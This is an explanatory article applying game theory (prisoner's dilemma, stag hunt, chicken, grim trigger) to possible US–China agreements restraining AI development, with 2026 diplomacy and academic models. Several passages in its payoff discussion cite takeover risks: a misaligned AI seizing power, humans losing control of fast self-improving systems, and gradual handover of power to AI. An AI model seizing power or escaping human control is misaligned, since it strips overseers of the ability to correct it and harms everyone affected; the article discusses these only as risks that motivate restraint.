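# Self-Enforcing AI Agreements and Reciprocal Restraint Between the United States and China

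## What a self-enforcing agreement is, and where the United States and China stand

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the other would likely respond. Economists use the idea to explain why firms honour deals that no court would uphold, and scholars of international politics use it to explain why hostile states sometimes keep to arms limits. It matters for artificial intelligence because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, compete openly for first place, and answer to no authority that could hold either of them to a promise to slow down. Restraint here means developing or using AI less than a state could, whether by stopping, slowing or staying under a limit.

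### An agreement without a judge

If a supplier breaks an ordinary contract, the buyer can sue. A judge decides whether a breach occurred and sets the damages, and the state enforces the ruling. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), by the economist Lester Telser, describes agreements in which no third party decides whether someone has broken the terms or estimates the damage. The injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement. Each party therefore stays in only while it expects to do better by continuing than by leaving. The penalty for cheating is the loss of the agreement's future benefits, so a party that gets little from the agreement has little to lose by breaking it.

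The United States and China are in roughly this position. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have consented, and both countries hold a veto in the UN Security Council. When the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected the 2016 arbitral award on the South China Sea. An AI treaty could still have a detailed text, inspectors and a commission to hear complaints. These would help each side see what the other was doing and settle what counts as a breach, but they could not make either side comply.

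Compliance alone is weak evidence that an agreement matters, though, because two states will keep a promise not to do something that neither wanted to do. An agreement has an effect only if at least one side would behave differently without it.

### Holding back or racing

The simplest model has two states, each choosing to hold back or to race without knowing what the other will choose. A state receives T (for temptation) if it alone races, M if both hold back, R if both race, and S if it alone holds back, which leaves it exposed. Gan (November 2026) uses T = 3.2, M = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 as illustrative values, not estimates. The table lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

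| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **US races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If Washington expects China to hold back, racing brings it 3.2 and restraint 2.5. If it expects China to race, racing brings 1.0 and restraint 0.6. Racing is therefore Washington's best choice whatever China does. Beijing faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0 each, though both would prefer the 2.5 each would get from mutual restraint. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. The mutual race is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. Even if both promised beforehand to hold back, each would still do better by breaking the promise.

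The game changes if T falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and the other payoffs stay the same. T might be lower because a lone racer runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (2.5 against 2.2), while racing remains the best reply to racing. This is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is above four in seven, or about 57 percent. Below that, even a government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will race, for fear of holding back alone and getting S.

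Talking may not solve the coordination game, even though neither side wants to cheat a partner that it trusts. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A state that has privately decided to race still gains if the other holds back (2.2 instead of 1.0 in the altered example). It would therefore promise restraint whatever it meant to do, so the other side learns nothing from its promise. Talking can still help by defining restraint, but trust has to come from somewhere else, such as conduct that an insincere state would lose by imitating.

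No agreement is possible if either government values the race above mutual restraint, so that its R exceeds its M. That government has nothing to gain from a deal, and better inspection or tougher retaliation would not change that.

All of this describes a single round. Telser's remedy is to end the relationship, which works only if the relationship would otherwise have continued. In the original example, a state that cheats a restrained partner gains 0.7 once. If the partner then abandons the agreement, the cheater loses 1.5, the difference between M and R, in every later period. A self-enforcing agreement on AI would have to make those later losses outweigh the immediate gain.

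### What the two states could hold back

"Holding back" could mean several different things. The states could limit training runs, the computations that produce a new model, by forbidding runs above some number of operations. They could limit compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run their models. They could also restrict particular uses, such as cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, without limiting development.

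A fourth target is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Many of the people closest to the technology worry most about this target, because AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" such automation. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not specify how the pacing would work.

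The payoffs of an agreement depend on what it restricts. A state loses almost nothing by giving up a use it never valued, but it may lose its lead if it halts its largest training runs.

### The diplomacy of 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first summit took place in Beijing in May, and officials planned follow-up talks on AI for September. Those talks looked uncertain for a while, and one report denied that they would happen, but they took place as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

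Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had a fairly narrow aim. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. They would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence" is its term for AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. They extended their trade truce as well.

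The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and the comparison is fair but limited. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrict what either side builds.

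Bessent described the next step in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct alert channel while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also reporting on the speech, adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent has also said that later discussions could cover protocols for responding to critical threats. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) lists uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as examples of such threats.

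Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke out against strong regulation of AI. The most concrete result was a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent announced on 20 November. He said the pledge had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If that is right, the pledge is evidence that the governments can agree on something, but weak evidence that they could agree to give up an advantage. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced tighter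 restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits either side's AI development. Neither has agreed to cap training runs or compute, or to slow automated research. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What each government says it wants

On 8 September, before the first dialogue, Bessent rejected the idea of a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the game's terms, he was claiming that racing is the best reply to racing. That is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, since R exceeds S in each, so it is unclear from his statement whether Washington would hold back if it were confident that Beijing would too. The Center for American Progress saw the same ambiguity, offering an optimistic reading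 in which Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation and a pessimistic one in which nothing would.

Other American statements favour the pessimistic reading. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that at the September summit Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as its protection probably puts T above M. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That would rule out a supranational regulator but not a self-enforcing agreement, which needs no such body. Public statements are also poor evidence of private preferences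 when a negotiation may be coming, because a government that would accept a deal has reason to appear not to need one.

The Chinese government speaks more favourably of safeguards. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The foreign ministry welcomes talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither Xi nor the ministry offered in these statements to slow Chinese development.

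A commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV, published around the start of September, was more specific, and many observers took it as Beijing's terms for the talks. It called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It also demanded that the United States, before asking China to restrict its models, prove that any rules would bind American companies, including through outside audits.

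The Center for American Progress considers the second condition already mostly met. It points out that Washington had restricted the release of some American models but no Chinese ones, that state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and that an Illinois law will require independent audits. This assessment seems generous, because the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028, and the administration had kept its framework for controlling model releases secret, so Beijing could hardly use it to check whether American companies were under any real constraint.

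The first condition is probably the harder one. Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese development, while Washington defends its technological lead on security grounds. Both could accept a rule against "genuine" threats and still disagree about nearly every case. The Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to settle on a narrow definition in September and to open an emergency channel. They agreed on the channel but not on a definition.

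The think tank also suggests why China might want American restraint for its own sake. The Communist Party, it argues, probably thinks it can control China's own laboratories but fears that an American company, rushing to release under commercial pressure, will produce an uncontrollable model. This is conjecture, though it fits Xi's repeated emphasis on human control. If it is correct, China would gain from an American slowdown even without slowing down itself. For restraint to be mutual, Beijing would also have to prefer holding back over racing ahead while the Americans stood still.

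## Whether AI's payoffs make racing the best choice

With the illustrative payoffs, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but lowering T from 3.2 to 2.2 would turn it into a coordination game. The four payoffs depend on what a lead in AI is worth, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much each side's choice changes that likelihood. Most disputes over which game the two countries are playing come from disagreement about one of these inputs, so it helps to know how much each would have to change to produce a different game.

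### Where the four payoffs come from

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates each state's payoff from what it stands to gain, its chance of surviving, and a deduction for racing or pausing. Survival is worth 1, and sole control over the most powerful AI adds 4. If both states race or both pause, each expects half of that control, which adds 2. A catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10 percent if neither state races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2, whatever happens afterwards.

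Each payoff is the chance of survival times the value of surviving, minus the cost:

| Outcome for a state | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It alone races (T) | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both hold back (M) | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone holds back (S) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A side that races while the other holds back gets all of the control instead of half. It takes on 10 more percentage points of risk and 0.6 in extra cost, but still ends up 0.7 better off than under mutual restraint. Each side does 1.5 better when both hold back than when both race, with 0.9 of that coming from lower risk and 0.6 from the saved cost.

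Gan had no evidence from which to estimate the values of survival and control, so did not estimate them, but the results depend heavily on the ratio between the two.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | T | M | R | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race | Race |
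| One racer brings a 40% risk | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Hold back | Race |
| Two racers bring a 60% risk | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Race | Hold back |
| Control is worth 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Hold back | Hold back |

A single racer might be as dangerous as two, since it takes only one laboratory to build a system that nobody can control. If the risk is 40 percent whether one state races or both, the result is a coordination game. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other side will also hold back is above two in three. This threshold is higher than the four in seven that applied when only T fell, because a state that holds back alone now faces the greater danger too. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk from a lone racer passes 34 percent.

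Two racers might be much more dangerous than one if each cuts its safety work to stay ahead of the other. If the risk from two racers is 60 percent, racing remains the best reply to restraint, but a state whose rival is already racing does better to wait (a payoff of 0.6) than to join in (0.4). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In its stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way.

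A game of Chicken is bad for a self-enforcing agreement. The threat that the other side will also abandon the agreement and race is what deters cheating, and a state that prefers waiting to racing would not carry it out. According to Gan, responding to a breakout is worthwhile only if the share of control it recovers, weighted by the chance of survival, is worth more than the extra cost plus the extra danger to survival. The gain exceeds the losses in the original example (1.2 against 0.8) but not when the risk is 60 percent (0.8 against 1.0). Gan also simulates a scenario in which a full race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during a pause have made a race more survivable. Extreme danger therefore gives both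 states more reason to want an agreement, but it can remove the credible threat needed to enforce one.

In the last row, the value of control drops from 4 to 1, and restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither government would need an agreement. This holds for any value of control below 2. The prisoner's dilemma requires a value above about 2.7, and the game is chicken again between the two. In this model, a government in a prisoner's dilemma must therefore want control of AI nearly three times as much as it wants to survive without it. That seems an odd preference unless surviving without control means living at another state's mercy, as advocates of racing think it does.

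### A simpler model with a similar dividing line

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, reach a comparable result with fewer inputs in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety.

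Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. The four payoffs are:

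- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- M = 0.5A + 0.5B
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other country does, and this gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is cautious, a country that accelerates also loses c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries lose c anyway, so accelerating is always the best reply. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

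Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and the cautious country has a one in four chance of winning. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a cost of 1, T is 7 and M is 6, so each country accelerates. With a cost of 3, T drops to 5, and each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

A government could try to change the values in this formula. B would rise if countries shared the benefits of AGI or if the laggard could quickly copy the leader, and a country would then gain less by racing. Better evidence of danger would raise governments' estimates of c. None of these changes would make restraint the best response to a rival that races, because in this model the second country to accelerate adds no danger and incurs no extra loss. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, though they acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating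 countries were more dangerous than one. If the second racer adds more danger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), waiting becomes the best response to racing, as in the third row of Gan's variations.

The three also model the race as a series of investments, but the one-shot version is enough to show where most of the disagreement over AI lies, because each camp's position can be read as a claim about A − B, c or x.

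### The case for a decisive advantage

Racing looks most attractive if whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) can dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that circulated widely among American policymakers. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a few months' lead would become an enormous advantage in capability. The leading state could then overwhelm its rivals' militaries, perhaps including their nuclear forces.

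Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about treaties. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each will want to break out of any agreement and will expect the other to want the same. This corresponds to a very large value of control in Gan's model, and to A far above B and x close to zero in RAND's.

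Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but first set it out. They represent it with payoffs of T = 4, M = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, where only the order matters. They also list arguments that make delay look worse than it does in Gan's example. AI may bring cures and economic growth, which are worth more the sooner they come. Research on keeping AI under control may also require advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case a pause would slow safety work too. If a pause in Gan's example left the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent instead of 10, M would fall from 2.5 to 2.2, and the gain from racing against a restrained rival would grow from 0.7 to 1.0.

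Hunter Ash, a commentator who favours AI development, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison for AGI. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can retaliate if another state fires first. In Ash's view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, and a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

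The figure of 50 percent is about right for someone who believes the prize is enormous. As the value of control in Gan's formulas grows without limit, the risk needed to deter a lone racer rises from 34 percent towards a limit of 55 percent. Under mutual restraint, a state already expects half the control and has a 90 percent chance of surviving to use it, so racing for all of the control is worse if the chance of survival is below 45 percent. Even an unlimited prize therefore does not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma, but with a prize that large, a government must believe the risk is very high before it prefers restraint.

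### Why the same advantage makes racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why a race would be so dangerous. If an American project could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to stop it before completion, by cyberattack or by a limited strike on data centres. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. China might instead keep pace through espionage. It would then have no need to attack, but the United States would have lost its lead.

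Katzke and Futerman make a parallel argument about losing control. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they could not control it. A decisive lead also requires very fast progress, since rivals would otherwise catch up, and that leaves little time to develop methods of control. They also argue that the few people in charge of such a system would gain power over their own country as well as foreign ones, which could end American democracy. This last danger lowers T only for leaders who would regret it, since an official who expected to be among those few people might count it as a benefit.

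Their payoffs are M = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, which make a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so they say verification could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint five times as much as a lone victory. The coordination game derived from Gan's example requires confidence of two in three, so an inspection system good enough for the first game might be inadequate in the second.

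Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that understands the risk could race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will build. An agreement it trusted would weaken its reason to build by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will.

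*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, frames the question in terms that governments could in principle estimate. Let W be what a state gains by winning, compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and let D be what it loses in a catastrophe. If the rival is holding back, racing is the better choice only when the probability of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). If D equals W, the threshold is 50 percent, as Ash supposed. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent, a level of risk that the heads of some American AI companies have publicly accepted as realistic. If D is ninety-nine times W, the threshold is 1 percent.

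Gan's values fit this formula quite well. Under mutual restraint a surviving state has 3 and a sole winner has 5, so winning adds 2 and a catastrophe takes away 3. The formula gives a threshold of 40 percent, which the costs of racing and pausing and the risk that remains under restraint lower to the 34 percent found earlier. Ash and the essay disagree mainly about how much a state already has to lose. For a government content with its position, a catastrophe is many times worse than victory is good, but a government that thinks its survival or its place in the world depends on winning will put W much closer to D.

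The formula does not include how bad it is to lose, although much of the public argument is about that. If the rival is truly holding back, nobody loses the race, so fear of defeat cannot by itself make racing the best reply to restraint. This is a strong point against Ash, but the fear still matters, because the worse it is to lose, the more a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. If defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back when it puts the chance of the other's restraint above 44 percent. If defeat is worth −5, that chance must be above 71 percent.

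Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a higher probability of catastrophe. A misaligned AI might seize power, or a small group might misuse an obedient one. A rival might start a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions might bring down a society that could have survived each of them, or competition might lead humans to gradually hand over power to AI. Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, rejecting one gives a reader little reason to reject the others. Four independent risks of 10 percent each give a 34 percent chance that at least one occurs, which is the point where Gan's example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. However, the dangers may not be fully independent, and the prospect of a gradual loss of power is less likely to influence a government worried about next year.

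They are less convincing when they suggest that racing could be warranted only if the rival is certain to race. This is nearly true with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, where a country should race only if it believes the chance that its rival will race is at least eight in nine. In Gan's coordination game, a one in three chance is enough.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that speed is clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds. If it is not, calling the contest an arms race assumes too much. In Gan's formulas, holding back is best even against a racing rival if the risk of catastrophe is above 70 percent and is the same whether one state races or both do. The essay's model reaches that point only when catastrophe is certain, because it leaves out the cost of racing.

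### How far nuclear weapons limit the prize

In all of these arguments, AI would, or at least could, give one side a decisive advantage. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes that it would do so against a nuclear power. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly every weapon launched in reply. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

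A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse them under real conditions. AGI might improve the plan, but nobody could know by how much, so a leader would still be risking several cities on an untested estimate. The defender could make a strike harder by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

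Even a perfect missile defence would not rule out a nuclear attack, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or place them on the seabed near its ports. Fearon cites Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia seems to have developed partly because of American missile defences. He accepts that a god-like AI able to control people's minds would defeat such measures, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

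Fearon uses North Korea to show that a larger economy gives a country little advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea's population is 7 percent the size of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into giving up its weapons. If AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's, Fearon would expect a similar stalemate. Conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

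If Fearon is right, coming second is much less dangerous than Aschenbrenner supposes. In RAND's model, B then rises towards A. In Gan's, the value of control falls, and a fall from 4 to below 2 would remove the reason to race. It is unclear whether Fearon's argument lowers the value that far, because it concerns conquest and coercion over vital interests. He allows that AGI could help a state seize or defend less vital territory, and that improved targeting could matter in the opening stages of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The economic rewards of leading also remain. Governments compete hard for prizes smaller than world domination, and in RAND's model even a modest prize creates a prisoner's dilemma if c is also modest.

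*Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that the first state to build AGI would have such an advantage that deterrence would no longer work, and each side would rush out an unsafe system to get ahead of the other. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear the rival's success more. Such a region can exist, because fear alone can cause a race in a coordination game. But the commentary assumes the decisive advantage that Fearon disputes, and does not answer his point that a nuclear state would have many ways to restore its deterrent.

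Fearon's argument also supports Katzke and Futerman less than it first appears to. They predict war because China would see American superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If China's deterrent is safe, China has less reason to attack, and racing alone becomes less dangerous for the United States. Fearon's argument therefore lowers both the prize and part of the risk. A government that believes in the huge prize but not in the danger would have the most reason to race, and neither position logically rules out that combination of beliefs.

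### Risk that builds up over time

A government that doubts any single AI project will end in catastrophe may still worry about a long series of them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, examines this possibility through a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds the possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse.

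The result changes when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI capabilities to others. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation, particularly on preventing that spread. One reason may be that a small monthly risk becomes large over time. If a race carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each month, a government looking one month ahead has little reason to stop, but over 21 months the chance rises to about 35 percent. If one racer alone produces that much risk, it is enough to turn Gan's example into a coordination game.

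Accumulating risk favours restraint only to the extent that restraint stops the accumulation. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of continuing to use existing models. Pausing training immediately ends the first danger but leaves the second, which safety research can reduce. If most of the danger came from models already in use, two states could stop training new ones and still face nearly the same risk. In Gan's example, M would then exceed R by little more than the 0.6 saved in costs, instead of by 1.5.

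### When the two governments see different risks

The models mostly assume that the two governments agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and list differing perceptions among the factors that could change their results. Gan describes the probabilities in the agreement game as the risks that governments perceive. A government acts on the risk it perceives, and neither Washington nor Beijing knows the true risk.

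Suppose Washington thinks a lone racer brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, Beijing thinks it brings 40 percent, and both put the risk from two racers at 40 percent. Washington faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would rather hold back if Washington does, but if it knows what Washington believes, it will race too. Each then gets a payoff of 1.0 by its own estimate, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back. The outcome is the same if the beliefs are reversed. Both may race even if they both believe a lone racer brings a 40 percent risk, because neither is confident that the other believes it.

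Greater fear on one side does not necessarily lead both sides to hold back. If Beijing thought any race carried an 80 percent risk, it would value waiting at 0 and joining a race at −0.2, so it would wait even if the United States raced ahead. Washington, still believing that a lone racer faces a 20 percent risk, would expect a payoff of 3.2 from racing. A government therefore has reason to appear less worried than it is, which makes it harder for either side to learn what the other thinks.

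Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts. If one side feared that the other was about to gain the ability to launch a successful first strike, it could attack preventively even if such a strike was technically impossible. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, leaders who have not accepted his argument could still race. Mueller also suggests that China's leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to use it more effectively. If so, they see a much smaller gap between A and B than Washington does.

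The two governments' plan to share methods for testing advanced models could bring their estimates of the risk closer together, but it would not necessarily lead them to restraint. The governments would face a coordination game if the tests persuaded both that a lone racer brings a 40 percent risk, but a prisoner's dilemma if the tests persuaded both that the risk was 20 percent. In the second case, each would also have less doubt about what the other would do.

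## How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

Better information about AI's dangers might leave both governments convinced that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they had to choose only once, each would race. But the United States and China will go on dealing with each other for years, so a state that breaks an agreement this year would face the other side's response next year, which can leave it worse off than if it had kept the agreement.

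### Weighing one breach against the future

Suppose each state holds back as long as the other has always held back, and races forever after a single breach. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. The payoffs of the running example now arrive in every period. Each state multiplies the next period's payoff by a discount factor, δ (delta), between 0 and 1, a payoff two periods away by δ², and so on.

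A state that keeps the agreement receives M in every period, worth M/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and R in every later period, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − M)/(T − R).

The numerator is what the cheater gains in the period of the breach, and the denominator is how far its payoff then falls once both sides race. With T = 3.2, M = 2.5 and R = 1.0, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A state would keep this agreement even if it valued the next period only a third as much as the present one.

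The threat of permanent racing is believable here because each country's best response to the other's racing is to race too. It would not be believable in a game of chicken, where the best response is to back down. Permanent racing is the harshest punishment available, and a later section considers milder ones.

### Why racing remains possible

Repeated dealings make restraint possible but not certain. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because if each state expects the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by holding back, no matter how patient it is.

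Many other equilibria are possible. According to the folk theorem, if both sides are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each side more than it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1.0 in the running example. For instance, they could sustain a lopsided deal in which the United States races alone every fifth period and both hold back in the other four. The United States would then average 2.64 and China 2.12, and both would still prefer the deal to a race.

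So repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a coordination game, in which each state has to guess which equilibrium the other is playing. The table shows how sure a state must be that its rival follows grim trigger rather than always racing.

| δ | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | No confidence is enough |
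| 0.35 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 3% |

At a δ of 0.35, an agreement is possible in theory, but a government would need to be nearly 80 percent sure that its rival would reciprocate before risking it. At 0.9, it hardly needs to trust the rival, because it loses 0.4 only once (the gap between R and S) if it holds back and the rival turns out to be racing, while success brings an extra 1.5 in every period.

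### A known last round

This reasoning holds only if the dealings have no known end. Suppose both governments knew that their dealings would stop after ten years. In the tenth year, neither could lose any future benefit by cheating, so both would race. Both would also race in the ninth year, because restraint then could not prevent a race in the tenth. The same argument applies to every earlier year, so the agreement would collapse at the start.

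Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives little practical weight to the problem that cooperation can unravel when its final date is known. The unravelling depends on both sides knowing that date and knowing that the other knows it, and small changes to that assumption can preserve cooperation. A treaty's expiry date also need not be the last round, because the parties can renew the treaty, and breaking it early would spoil their chance of doing so.

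### What makes up the discount factor

Patience is the most familiar part of δ but probably not the most important, because a government that discounts the future by 5 percent a year has a yearly δ of 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.32.

Leaders' time in office may matter more. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi Jinping faces no term limit. A president who cared only about results before leaving office would have little time left to suffer retaliation, and would know roughly when that time ended. But parties, militaries and civil servants stay longer, and may defend an agreement after the leader who signed it has left. Fearon doubts that leaders' personal impatience explains much of why some states discount the future more than others. He lists unstable governments, elections and unpredictable domestic pressure to break a deal as other sources of discounting.

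The agreement might also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a war over Taiwan or a collapse of the trade truce. If this risk is 20 percent a year, a yearly δ of 0.95 falls to 0.76. A country then has less to lose by cheating, because it might have lost the agreement's future benefits anyway.

The last part is the length of a period, which in the formula is the time a state can race alone before the other detects the breach and responds. Fearon explicitly includes a detection lag and notes that nobody would gain from cheating if states could detect and answer it instantly. With a yearly δ of 0.76, the agreement in the running example survives any lag up to about four years, since 0.76 to the fourth power is about 0.33.

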